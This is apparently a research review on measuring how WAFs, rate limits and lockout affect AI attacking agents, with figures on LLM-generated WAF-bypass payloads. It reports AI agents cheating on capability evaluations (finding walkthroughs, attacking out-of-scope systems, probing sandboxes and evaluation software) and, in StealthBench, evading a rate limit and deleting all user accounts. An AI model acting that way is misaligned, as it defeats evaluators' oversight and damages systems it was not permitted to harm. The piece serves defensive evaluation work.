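A useless defence looks effective if a tester runs the agent on every target with the defence off, then switches it on only for the targets that the agent solved. A tester might do this to save money, reasoning that a defence can't stop an attack that would have failed anyway.

Suppose there are 100 targets and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each one on any attempt. It solves about 50 on the first pass. The tester reruns those 50 behind a WAF that does nothing, and the agent solves about 25. Success on these targets has fallen from 100% to 50% by chance alone. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens here because the tester kept only the targets that the agent happened to solve the first time.

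The error is smaller when targets differ in difficulty, but it doesn't disappear. If the agent solves half of the targets 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the second pass succeeds on about 82% of the selected targets, so the useless WAF still appears to lower the success rate by 18 points. In the example with 40 applications, the tester would have rerun 28 and seen the agent solve 18 of them, a drop of 36 points instead of 20. The tester would also have missed the two applications that the agent solved only with the WAF on.

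The tester can fix this by running both arms on every target. If that costs too much, the tester can hold a qualifying round to find solvable targets, discard its results, and run both arms again on the targets that qualified. In the example of the useless WAF and the agent with a 50% success rate, both arms would then score about 50%. The result would apply only to targets that the agent can sometimes solve when the defences are off.

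### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success alongside the success rate, because an attacker who can keep trying may not mind failing often. Cost per success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. In the web-shop example, the WAF halves the success rate but raises the cost per success 2.8 times, from $16.67 to $46.67, because the attacker needs twice as many runs per success and each run costs 1.4 times as much ($14 instead of $10).

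Averaging cost over successful runs alone can greatly understate the cost of achieving a success. In one of Irregular's challenges, which required moving between machines on a network, a model succeeded in 4.16% of runs. A successful run cost $7.15, because the agent stopped when it reached the goal. The average across all runs was $40.18, because failed runs usually continued to the limit. Including failed runs, the cost per success was $965, about 135 times the cost of a successful run.

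The same mistake can make a defence seem to help the attacker in an on/off test. Suppose 30 of the undefended runs succeed quickly for $4 each and another 30 succeed slowly for $12 each, so the average successful run costs $8. If a WAF stops all the slow attacks and none of the quick ones, that average falls to $4. Attacks then appear to cost half as much, even though the WAF has stopped half of those that would have succeeded.

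When successes are rare, the cost per success is very uncertain. A rate of 4.16% could mean one success in 24 runs, and in that case a second success would have roughly halved the $965. Testers can show the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of runs from each arm, with replacement, and recalculating the cost each time.

If no run succeeds, the tester can report only a lower limit on the cost per success. Thirty failed runs at $14 each cost $420. The true success rate could still be as high as 10%, so the cost per success could be as low as $140. Irregular recommends stating how much the tester spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one the tester abandoned after $2.

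Whether a 2.8-fold increase in cost would deter an attacker depends on the starting cost. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a test in which three AI models from 2025 attacked ten web targets modelled on real security flaws. The agents solved nine, six for less than $1 per success and three for between $1 and $10, including the cost of failed runs. At 2.8 times the cost, each of those six would still come to less than $3 per success, and companies had paid bounties of thousands of dollars for several of the original flaws. These figures exclude the cost of building the agent and paying people to supervise it. When the agents had to search a whole domain for flaws instead of attacking one named site, costs rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, only a little less than the WAF's effect in the web-shop example.

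Dollar figures also go out of date quickly as model prices fall, so the tester should report tokens as well. It helps to list other spending separately, such as the cost of renting extra source addresses to get around a block.

Cost per success matters most when an attacker can try many systems and retry without consequences. As Irregular points out, it matters less when a failed attempt alerts the defender or closes the path. Stealth and the chance of succeeding within the first few attempts then matter more.

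### Success at different budgets

A single budget limit can make delay look like prevention. Suppose a tester compares two WAFs and records how often the agent succeeds within different numbers of tokens:

| Token budget per run | No WAF | WAF A | WAF B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 million | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| 50 million | 60% | 55% | 30% |

The two WAFs look equally effective with a limit of 10 million tokens, but differ when the agent is given more. WAF A mainly slows the agent down, and nearly all of its benefit is gone by 50 million tokens. The extra tokens bring no further successes against WAF B, so it seems to stop some attacks altogether.

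Real agents gain a lot from larger budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Long runs are also affordable. With the 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

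AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take skilled humans longer also take agents more tokens. None of the models AISI tested completed its range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Attacking a defended target is in effect a longer task than attacking the same target undefended, because the agent has to find the flaw and then get past the control. A tight limit would probably exaggerate the effect of the defence.

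The tester can measure success at many token budgets from one set of runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, made five attempts at each task with a high token limit, recorded how many tokens each success took, and plotted cumulative success against tokens. In an on/off test, plotting one curve with defences on and another with them off shows the gap at every budget up to the limit. If the curve with defences on is still rising at the limit, the test shows the defences' effect only up to that budget. Under a rate limit, the attacker may run out of time before it runs out of tokens, so a second plot against time is useful.

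One long run is not equivalent to several short ones with the same total budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the effects of the agent's earlier actions persist in the environment. Perimeter defences widen the difference, because each fresh run in an experiment starts with an unblocked address and a lockout counter at zero, while a real attacker's second attempt may start with a blocked address and a counter above zero.

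Cost per success also varies with the budget. AISI found that it first falls, because very short runs hardly ever succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that are already hopeless. An attacker would presumably stop where cost per success is lowest, so the fairest comparison is between the lowest points of the defended and undefended curves. Suppose 25 of the 30 successes against the defended web shop had occurred by the time the average run had cost $5. Stopping there would cost the attacker $20 per success instead of $46.67. The undefended curve may also have a cheaper stopping point.

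### Measuring stealth

The defender's logs can provide four measures of stealth: the number of alerts per run, the share of runs that the defender detects, the time to the first alert, and the share of runs that succeed before detection. All four depend on what counts as an alert or a detection. Automated scanners probe public websites all day, so defenders rarely investigate a single suspicious line in a log. A tester might define detection as 20 blocked requests from one address within five minutes, after checking that legitimate traffic hardly ever triggers this rule. The rule, like the WAF's settings, has to stay the same once the runs begin.

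The undefended arm has no WAF, so it produces no WAF alerts, however noisy the agent is. The placebo arm, where the WAF logs everything but blocks nothing, is a better comparison. Suppose the agent sets off 12 alerts in a typical placebo run and 45 in a typical run with blocking. The extra alerts probably come from retries after a block, in which case blocking makes the attack easier to notice even when it doesn't stop it. For this comparison, the detection rule should count all requests that the WAF flags, whether or not it blocks them. Another option is to put a separate sensor in every arm, including the one without a WAF.

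Alert counts tend to vary widely between runs. A single run with a bulk scanner might set off 40,000 alerts and dominate the average, so the median is usually more informative. Long runs also have more chances to trigger alerts, and counting alerts per 100 requests adjusts for that.

Only runs that trigger an alert have a time to first alert, so averaging that time leaves out the stealthiest runs, just as averaging cost over successful runs leaves out the failures. It is better to plot the share of runs still undetected after each minute, counting a run with no alert only for as long as it lasted.

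Success before detection combines the two outcomes that matter most to a defender: whether the attack succeeds and whether an alert comes first. In the web-shop example, an alert came before 25 of the 30 defended break-ins, so 5% of the 100 runs succeeded before any alert. If a security team takes 30 minutes to respond, and 15 of those 25 runs succeeded within 30 minutes of the first alert, then 20% of runs (those 15 plus the 5 with no earlier alert) would have succeeded before the team could intervene. This is only an estimate from logs, because a real response might make the agent change its approach.

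### What StealthBench measures

Another way to assess stealth is to judge the agent's conduct from the record of its run. Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, built 14 small practice targets based on mistakes that AI agents had made during real security tests. Each target has a careful solution and a reckless one, and the benchmark covers six kinds of mistake:

- leaking passwords or keys that the agent has found
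- making destructive or irreversible changes
- setting off WAFs, rate limiters or other monitoring, or failing to adapt after a block
- sending data that identifies the attacker or its tools
- letting internal notes leak into reports
- taking unnecessary actions that leave more traces

The prompt tells the agent to find the flag and doesn't mention stealth. After the run, three language models read the whole record and written criteria for that target, then decide by majority vote whether the agent made a stealth mistake. The main score, the safe success rate, is the share of runs in which the agent gets the flag without such a mistake.

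Eight models completed 771 valid runs and found the flag in 68% of them, but 44% of runs were both successful and clean. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of successful and clean runs, at 53.8%. GLM 5.2 solved the most tasks, 103 in 119 runs, though 36% of its runs were successful but reckless. Trinity Large was reckless in 6% of its runs, partly because it succeeded in 47 of 115.

One target tests whether agents slow down when they hit a rate limit. Agents found the flag there in 21% of runs, but never cleanly. In one run elsewhere in the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its request headers and bundled requests together to get around a rate limit. Dawson and Wood also calculated the cost per clean success. For GLM 5.2, a success cost $0.31 and a clean success $0.54. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were $1.12 and $2.05.

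These scores rate how the agent behaves, not whether a defender would have noticed. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a flaw to change an existing administrator's account, which gave it the flag, and then deleted all five user accounts. The judges reasonably called this reckless, but a WAF might have let all of those requests through without an alert. Some criteria also reflect the duties of a professional tester more than the interests of a criminal, who may not care about damaging a customer's account.

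The neutral prompt means that the benchmark measures a model's default habits. An attacker who wanted stealth would ask for it, and *StealthBench* doesn't show how much that would help. The judges were unanimous on 88% of runs, which suggests that the criteria are clear, but all three judge models were also among the eight agents under test, and no human experts have checked their verdicts yet. The test software may have encouraged some of the bad behaviour too. It stopped any command after 30 seconds, although some of the rate limits required a wait of 60, which made patience awkward for an agent. (A careful solution existed that didn't require waiting.)

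An on/off test could use both alerts and the record of the run. The alerts show what one particular defender would have seen, and the record can show why the agent triggered them.

### Successes that should not count

An agent can also get the flag without beating the defence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules, and aims at an unintended shortcut. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI analysed 475 runs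 per model, so 14.1% would be about 67 runs.

These are rates of attempted cheating. AISI used a language model to find the attempts and regards the rates as lower limits, because the model may have missed some. Asking the agents about their own cheating was unreliable, since they described it as wrong less than half of the time. AISI also reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand, and to the best of its knowledge the reported scores include no successful cheating. CAISI, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, searched its past evaluations and found models that had successfully cheated on coding and cyber benchmarks, for example by finding walkthroughs online.

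Like the attacks on outside systems, cheating may be more common in the defended arm, where more runs get stuck. In the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, one agent ran out of web attacks to try and began exploring its own sandbox. It found a badly configured database that contained the flag, and submitted the flag. AISI describes a model that kept trying to cheat on a task that a set-up error had made impossible. The model even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. In both cases legitimate methods had failed, but neither case compares cheating with a defence on and off, so the link to the defended arm is an inference.

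Cheating would usually hide part of a defence's effect. In the web-shop example, 40 undefended runs and 70 defended runs fail. If agents cheated by taking a shortcut in a fifth of each group, the tester would record 68 successes undefended and 44 defended, and the WAF's measured effect would shrink from 30 points to 24. This calculation assumes stuck agents are equally likely to cheat in both arms. If they cheat more readily after repeated blocks, the measured effect would shrink further.

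The tester therefore has to read the records of successful runs in both arms and decide beforehand which routes count, which is not always obvious. An agent that finds the application's direct address and goes around the WAF has exploited a mistake that real companies also make. That success is invalid in an experiment on how well the WAF filters attacks, but it might be the most important result in a test of the whole set-up. Real attackers also search the web for published ways around a WAF, but they would not normally find a walkthrough of their target, as an agent might when attacking a practice target.

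Invalid successes should stay in the total and count as failures, like runs that the tester stops for going out of scope. This rule may be slightly too strict, since an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded legitimately if it had carried on. The tester can show how much the rule matters by calculating the difference between the arms twice, counting invalid successes first as failures and then as successes.

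## How much does a web application firewall reduce an AI attacker's success?

No published experiment appears to have run one AI attacker against identical web targets with a web application firewall (WAF) on and off, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers have measured how often individual attack requests generated by language models get past a WAF. Those rates run from 0% to over 99%, depending on the WAF, its settings and the choice of attacks. An AI attacker's success rate can be much higher or much lower than the share of its requests that get past the WAF.

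### How a WAF decides what to block

A WAF splits each request into parts, such as the address, headers, cookies and form fields, and checks them against its rules. According to *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025), a rule usually consists of a part of the request, a comparison, a value and an action. For example, a rule might block any request whose search field contains the database command for deleting a table. Many rules use regular expressions, which are patterns that match many variants of a text.

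A web application firewall's rules are matched only against the request, regardless of whether the application has a flaw that the request could exploit. The firewall can therefore block harmless requests and let harmful ones through.

The simplest WAFs block a request as soon as one rule matches. The Core Rule Set, on which many WAFs base their own rules, adds up points instead. A match on a critical rule scores 5, and matches on less serious rules score 4, 3 or 2. The WAF blocks the request if the total reaches the anomaly threshold. At the recommended threshold of 5, one critical match is enough, and so are two matches worth 3 and 2. At a threshold of 10, the WAF allows a request with only a single critical match.

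Each paranoia level keeps all the rules of the levels below it and adds more, many of which react to unusual characters rather than to a recognisable attack. If the threshold stays the same, a WAF that blocks a request at level 1 will also block it at levels 2, 3 and 4. Moving up a level can therefore block more attacks and more legitimate requests, but never fewer of either.

Some WAFs use a machine-learning model alongside or instead of rules. The model learns from examples of attacks and normal traffic, then scores each request.

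### Agents behind a WAF

In PACEbench, the closest published test of agents, none of the seven models solved any of the three WAF tasks. Each task used a different open-source WAF: ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set, Naxsi or Coraza. Each model had up to five attempts at each task, so there were no successes in up to 105 attempts. Each model made at most 15 of those attempts, and 15 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18% per attempt.

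Liu and colleagues concluded that current models could not bypass such defences. But the models they tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, date from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark also puts undefended tasks in a separate category instead of pairing each defended target with an undefended copy. The zeros therefore don't measure how many successes the WAFs prevented, even setting aside the doubt about whether the tasks were solvable.

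Some papers state that WAFs weaken AI attackers but don't isolate the effect. In their introduction, Yu and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that agents do substantially worse in realistic environments with WAF interception, non-standard error messages and unstable networks. Their own experiments vary the model, the agent's design and the supply of attack templates, but not whether a WAF is present. Even if the claim is right, it combines three difficulties, so the WAF's share of the effect could be large or negligible.

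*ATOBench* (2026), which tests how agents verify flaws when the target returns misleading evidence, may contain a usable comparison. Its instructions to agents refer to a declared "defense posture" and forbid them to run WAF set-up scripts, so some of its targets may have a WAF. This would be an on/off test only if the same targets also ran without one.

### Attack requests at default settings

Most of the evidence comes from a simpler kind of experiment, in which a language model writes many payloads (the attack text inside a request), a script sends each one to a WAF, and the researchers count how many pass. The model doesn't have to explore a site, find a flaw or reach a goal.

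An early example is *GenXSS* (Babaey and Ravindran, 2025), which had GPT-4o write 264 cross-site scripting payloads and tried each on a deliberately vulnerable website, where 220 worked. ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set let through 174 of those 220 (79%), and 104 of 140 working payloads written by Google's Gemini Pro (74%). AWS WAF, a commercial product, stopped only one of the 220 GPT-4o payloads. The description of the set-up gives the rule set's version but not its paranoia level, so the ModSecurity test presumably used the default, level 1.

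These rates are high partly because the researchers' prompt contained four hand-made examples, chosen for already getting past the WAF. The researchers left out one of the three main types of cross-site scripting because they had no example of it that passed. The experiment therefore shows that a 2024 model could produce many working variations on a known bypass, but not how often it would find a bypass without help.

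Babaey and Ravindran grouped the payloads that had passed ModSecurity and used GPT-4o to write 15 new rules, which blocked 86% of those payloads. Since so few rules stopped about 150 payloads, the payloads were probably variations on a few ideas.

A larger study, *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026), covers SQL injection. It compared six methods that use language models with an imitation of SQLMap, a traditional attack tool. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The study produced 240,000 payloads and ran about 2.2 million tests against ten WAF configurations. Two were machine-learning research prototypes, two were commercial services, and six were ModSecurity and Coraza, each at paranoia levels 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the share of payloads that passed.

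| WAF | Best method with a language model | GPT-4o with a plain prompt | Imitation of SQLMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAF-Brain (research prototype) | 92.5% | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| CNN-WAF (research prototype) | 80.5% | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| Cloudflare | 49.5% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| AWS WAF | 33.0% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| ModSecurity, level 1 | 16.3% | 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Coraza, level 1 | 14.7% | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| ModSecurity, level 2 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
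| Coraza, level 2 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| ModSecurity, level 3 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Coraza, level 3 | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

The best method differs from row to row, so no single attacker achieved all the rates in the first column. GPT-4o with a library of known attacks did best against Cloudflare but got nothing past AWS WAF, ModSecurity or Coraza, presumably because their rules recognised those attacks. GPT-4o with a plain prompt did worse than the imitation of SQLMap's twenty-year-old approach against every rule-based and commercial WAF at the settings where anything passed.

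Karakoc and Yilmaz report an overall bypass rate of 22.7% for their best method. This figure averages 11 results: ten WAF configurations and a check of whether the payload ran on a real database. The method's payloads ran 64.2% of the time, and without the database check its average falls to 18.6%. The method that had ranked fourth then leads with 20.6%. An average across ten configurations has little practical meaning anyway, because a website normally has one WAF and the results range from 0% to 92%.

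Good examples made a large difference here as well. In a follow-up test, Karakoc and Yilmaz gave two of the methods 11 published attacks as a starting point. Against ModSecurity at level 1, the pass rate rose from 5.7% to 50.2% for one method and from 16.3% to 39.8% for the other. Much of this success came from the examples themselves. They scored 28.9% without any rewriting by a model, on the combined average that includes the database check, and 29.8% and 35.8% after the two methods rewrote them.

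The 50.2% figure should be treated with caution, because the same payloads passed Coraza at level 1 only 0.02% of the time. Both WAFs ran version 4.8.0 of the Core Rule Set, and their results were close in the main test. A gap this large suggests that the set-ups differed in some way, such as how the test script delivered the requests.

### What stricter settings add

Karakoc and Yilmaz sent the same payloads to all three paranoia levels, which in effect tests the stricter rules on and off, though with payloads instead of agents. For the most successful method, going from level 1 to level 2 cut the pass rate from 16.3% to 0.3% on ModSecurity and from 14.7% to 2.1% on Coraza. Going to level 3 made almost no further difference. Even when they started from the 11 published attacks, neither method got more than about 1% of its payloads past level 2 or 3 on either WAF.

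These cuts probably overstate how much level 2 would hinder an agent. As Karakoc and Yilmaz describe their methods, the models got feedback from the database or from a second language model that judged the payload. They did not see what the WAF blocked and try again. An agent that met a level 2 WAF could study which requests failed and look for something the extra rules miss, though it might find nothing.

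In the follow-up, one method got none of 5,000 payloads past ModSecurity at level 2. All 5,000 were derived from 11 attacks, so the result mainly shows that level 2 is good at blocking variants of those 11. If the payloads had been independent, the true pass rate would almost certainly be below 0.06%.

### What a WAF costs legitimate users

The study by Karakoc and Yilmaz included no benign requests, so it can't show how often the stricter levels block legitimate traffic. A WAF that blocked every request would have scored 0% in their table, the best possible result.

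In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 249 requests to ModSecurity at the default paranoia level of 1, with an anomaly threshold of 5. ModSecurity blocked 113 of 117 exploitable attacks (96.6%) and 15 of 75 benign requests (20%). Given the small samples, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 91.5% to 98.7% for attacks and 12.5% to 30.4% for benign requests.

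A false-positive rate of 20% is far higher than expected at level 1 of the Core Rule Set, where false alarms are rare according to its documentation. It can't be typical of ordinary browsing either, because site owners wouldn't keep using a WAF that raised so many false alarms. The requests were test cases for two practice applications, not a sample of live traffic. In the paper's main dataset, the researchers wrote the benign requests by hand to cover 23 business situations, and these may well include more awkward inputs than real visitors send. Nobody had tuned the WAF to the applications, and the rule set came from the older 3.3 series. The 20% is best read as the rate at which an untuned WAF can flag unusual but legitimate requests.

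None of these studies measured false positives at levels 2 and 3. But the levels are cumulative, so level 2, with its near-zero pass rates, would have blocked at least the 15 benign requests that level 1 blocked, and probably more. Tuning can reduce false positives, but the exemptions it adds also weaken the protection.

Replacing the rules with a language model would not obviously help. Sun and colleagues asked four recent models to judge the same requests. The models caught 94.9% to 98.3% of the exploitable attacks, about the same as ModSecurity, and wrongly flagged 28% to 40% of the benign requests.

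### Why two tests of the same level disagree

Branco, Cogo and Medeiros (2026), in *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System*, also tested ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set at level 1. They ran the SQL injection tests of Burp, a commercial web scanner, against a vulnerable practice application. ModSecurity missed 109 of the 901 malicious inputs, or 12.1%, which is more than three times the 3.4% miss rate that Sun and colleagues found.

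Much of the gap seems to come from what each team counted as an attack. Sun and colleagues calculated their 96.6% only from requests they had confirmed as exploitable. ModSecurity also flagged 45 of their 57 requests that looked like attacks but didn't work on the target. Counting all 174 attack-like requests lowers its catch rate to 90.8%. Branco and colleagues counted every input the scanner sent and don't report checking whether each one exploits anything. Scanners send many small probes to see how an application reacts, and these contain less for a rule to match than a complete attack does. The remaining gap between 90.8% and 87.9% is small enough to be chance.

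The mix of attacks also differed, and a rule set can be better at catching one kind than another. Burp's inputs were all SQL injection, while Sun and colleagues used five kinds of attack, taken from public collections and partly rewritten by language models. Branco and colleagues also looked for detections in ModSecurity's logs, while Sun and colleagues counted blocked requests.

The scanner result does agree with the study by Karakoc and Yilmaz, in which an imitation of SQLMap got 12.9% of its payloads past ModSecurity at level 1. For ordinary automated SQL injection, a pass rate of about one in eight at the default level looks fairly reliable. Rates in other cases vary widely. At what was probably the same level, 3% of the confirmed attacks passed in one study and 79% of the cross-site scripting payloads passed in another. A pass rate depends at least as much on the set of payloads as on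 the WAF, so it makes little sense to quote one without saying where the payloads came from.

### From a payload rate to an agent's success rate

An agent can send many payloads in one run and needs only one to get past the web application firewall (WAF). If the WAF blocks 85% of payloads and an agent makes 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. On this calculation, the WAF would hardly slow a persistent attacker.

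The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which is rarely true, because an agent usually takes one idea and varies it. If all 20 tries depend on the same trick, and the WAF either recognises it or doesn't, the chance that at least one gets through stays at 15%. If the 20 tries contain four independent ideas, the chance is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. The same payload pass rate can therefore give an agent anything from a 15% to a 96% chance of getting through, depending on how varied its tries are.

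The payload studies suggest that payloads often vary little. One sign of this is that 15 rules stopped most of the cross-site scripting payloads. Another comes from Karakoc and Yilmaz, who found that the method that got 49.5% of its payloads past Cloudflare was also the most repetitive, with only 23% of its payloads unique. They observe that less varied payloads can pass more often overall, but do badly if the initial choice fails. A high average pass rate may therefore reflect a few patterns that happened to work, which a defender could block with a new rule.

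An attacking agent can see when the WAF has blocked a request and change its approach, so its tenth try may be more likely to get through than its first.

A request that gets past the firewall must also work as an attack. Karakoc and Yilmaz examined all 813 payloads that their most successful method had got past ModSecurity at level 1, and found that 11.2% were malformed and 29.3% were simple always-true conditions that they judged to be no real threat. Without these, the pass rate drops from 16.3% to about 9.7%, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds drops from 97% to 87%. These lower figures may be slightly too low, because an always-true condition is enough to expose records on some applications.

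Payloads that run successfully may not be the ones that get past a firewall. The method with the highest database score in the main test produced payloads that ran successfully 64% of the time, but none got past ModSecurity or Coraza. The method with the best results against those two WAFs produced payloads that ran successfully 37% of the time. Multiplying a method's success rate by its pass rate probably won't give the share of payloads that do both, because that calculation assumes the two properties are unrelated.

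Many attacks also need several requests. Suppose that reading the flag from a database takes five, and each has a 15% chance of passing the WAF. If the chances were independent, fewer than one attack in 10,000 would get all five through. In practice, an agent can reuse a form of request that the WAF has accepted, so later requests are much more likely to pass than the first. Similarity between requests therefore makes it harder for an agent to find a way in, but easier to continue once it has.

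Blocked tries can also reveal the attacker. At the default level's 15% pass rate, an agent needs about seven independent tries on average to get one request through. At the 0.3% that the best method achieved against ModSecurity at level 2, it needs more than 350. If a security team gets an alert after 20 blocked requests from one address within five minutes, and the agent sends requests fast enough to reach that limit, it would trigger the alert before its first success about 4% of the time at the default level and about 95% of the time at level 2. Given enough tries, the agent would eventually get past either setting, but at level 2 it would probably be noticed unless it spread its requests out.

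A simple formula shows what a payload rate leaves out. Let *U* be the agent's success rate with the WAF off. Let *m* be the share of those successes that depend on a request the WAF would block, and let *a* be the share of such cases in which the agent finds another way within its budget. If the WAF has no other effect on the agent, its success rate with the WAF on is:

*D* = *U* × (1 − *m* + *m* × *a*)

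In the web-shop example with a placebo WAF, *U* is 60%, *m* is 83% (50 of the 60 successes), *a* is 40% (20 of those 50) and *D* is 30%.

A payload study gives at best a rough idea of *m* and doesn't measure *a*, which almost entirely determines how much the WAF helps. If 15% of typical payloads pass, *m* might be around 85% for attacks of that type. With *U* at 60%, the agent's success rate behind the WAF could then be anywhere from 9%, if it never finds another way, to 60%, if it always does.

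The estimate of *m* applies only to flaws that a WAF can detect. Of the 70 web targets that Yu and colleagues assembled, 27 had injection flaws, which most WAF rules address. Another 18 had faults in access control, configuration or business logic, where an attacker's request often looks like a legitimate one. For these targets, *m* may be close to zero, and the WAF would make little difference however strict its settings. An agent that can choose among several flaws might pick one that the WAF is unlikely to detect.

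Payload rates also miss attacks that rely on a WAF and an application parsing the same request differently. Akhavani and colleagues found this weakness in several widely used WAFs at their default settings.

An on/off test could measure all three quantities. The undefended arm gives *U*, and the log of the placebo arm shows which successful runs contained a request that the WAF would have blocked. The tester can replay a run without that request to check whether its success depended on it. The success rate in the blocking arm then gives *a*. Repeating the blocking arm at levels 1 and 2, with the same legitimate traffic sent through both, would also show how many break-ins the stricter level prevents for each extra customer it turns away.

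## How much do lockout, rate limiting and MFA hold back an AI attacker?

No published test appears to run one AI attacker against identical targets with and without account lockout or a rate limit, so nobody knows how much either control lowers an agent's success rate. For multi-factor authentication (MFA), the large studies cover account takeovers in 2018 and 2022, before AI agents could plausibly have played a part. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) switched defences on and off for AI agents, but those defences act on a machine that the attacker has already compromised. For lockout, rate limiting and MFA, simple arithmetic still shows a good deal about how each setting affects an attack and how a careless test could get the wrong answer.

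### Rate limiting against the clock

A rate limit's effect depends on the number of requests it accepts, the time window and what it counts by. The window matters even if the average rate stays the same. Limits of 60 requests a minute and 3,600 an hour both allow an average of one request a second, but the hourly limit lets an attacker send all 3,600 in the first few minutes.

A rate limit that counts by source address is weak against an attacker with many addresses, and it can block a whole office whose staff share one. Counting by account avoids both problems, but it can't cover pages that visitors reach without logging in. Counting by session is weakest if a visitor can reset the limit by deleting a cookie.

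Suppose an attack needs 6,000 requests, perhaps to find an unlinked page. It takes 100 minutes at 60 requests a minute and 10 hours at 10 a minute. If the test stops every run after two hours, the attack succeeds under the first limit and fails under the second. The stricter limit only slows the attack, and an attacker could leave a script running overnight, but a tester who looked only at success rates would conclude that the limit blocks it.

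With a two-hour cap, a rate limit below 50 requests a minute appears to stop this attack completely, while a higher one appears useless. A 12-hour cap would lower that threshold to about eight a minute, and both limits in the example would look useless.

An agent can wait out a rate limit with very little effort if it can leave the work to a script, but the harness may not allow that. The harness in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) ended every command after ten minutes. The experiment did not test rate limits, but under a limit of 10 requests a minute, a script would send only 100 requests before the harness stopped it. The agent would have to start the script 60 times to send 6,000 requests, unless it could run the script in the background. A test report should therefore state the command timeout as well as the time cap.

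The tester should set the time cap from the number of requests that successful runs send in the undefended arm. If a typical successful run sends 400 requests, a limit of 60 a minute adds at most seven minutes. If it sends 40,000, the run needs at least 11 hours. When runs that long are impractical, the tester can make the target smaller. Hiding the page among 600 possible addresses instead of 6,000 would cut the 10-hour search to one hour. The tester should also fix the number of source addresses, because an attacker using six of them, with a limit of 10 requests a minute per source address, would bring the original search back down to 100 minutes.

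*From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), an evaluation of language models as penetration testers, lists throttling as a type of failure, in which the model sends too many automated requests and cannot continue within practical limits. Such a list doesn't show how many of those runs would have succeeded without the limit. Logs should record who imposed the limit, because the company that provides the model may also throttle an agent, whether the target's defences are on or off.

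### A rate limit that looked like a content filter

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, the June 2026 study, comes closest to testing a rate limit in isolation. It uses four small servers to stand in for applications built on language models. One has no defences, and another refuses prompts that match known attack phrases. A third has "budget" controls, which cap the length of answers, permit only one model, and limit each address to five requests a second. The fourth combines all of these defences with two further controls.

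In the main test, a scanner recorded 40 signs of weakness on the undefended server and six on the budget server. All 12 findings for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, disappeared even though the budget server doesn't check what prompts contain. The scanner sent its attacks one after another from a single address, used up the allowance, and got errors for later requests regardless of their content.

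A second test sent 60 attack prompts and 300 reworded versions to each server. At full speed, the budget server and the fully defended server blocked 98% to 100% of them. The researcher then added a 300-millisecond delay between requests, which kept the traffic below the limit. With the delay, the budget server blocked nothing, and the fully defended server blocked 10% of the original prompts and 2% of the reworded ones, the same as the server with only the phrase filter.

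The rate limit had produced almost all of the apparent protection. The delays needed to avoid it add up to less than two minutes for 360 requests.

Slowing the requests is useful because it removes the effect of the rate limit without changing the target. If the server still blocks requests, it does so for another reason. A tester could do something similar with an AI attacker by adding test arms in which the harness enforces a minimum gap between requests. The agent would then never reach the limit, but it would also have less time for everything else.

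We can learn little about ordinary websites from these results, because the servers are simple stand-ins that mostly echo the prompt, and many of the attacks on them consist of a single message. On a real site, an attacker may need thousands of requests to find a flaw and then several more that build on each other. The rate limit was also loose, at 300 requests a minute. The attackers were scripted scanner modules, with a language model used only to reword prompts in advance. A script keeps sending requests after an error, while an AI attacker can read the message "too many requests" and wait.

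The phrase filter sent its refusals as successful responses, so a monitor that looks only at status codes would have missed them. The scanner triggered error codes only on the two servers with budget controls. A rate limit that would barely delay a patient attacker can therefore still expose one that sends requests too fast.

### Account lockout and the number of accounts

A lockout policy sets how many failed logins are allowed, over what period, and what the system does when that limit is reached. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of a U.S. government security requirement, lets each organisation choose the numbers. Its listed actions include locking the account for a set time or until an administrator releases it, delaying the next login, and notifying an administrator.

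*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets the current U.S. federal limit on failed logins. A login service may allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. It must then disable that authenticator until the user registers it again. Agencies may set a lower limit. The number is a compromise between the risk of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering accounts. Against a six-digit code, 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

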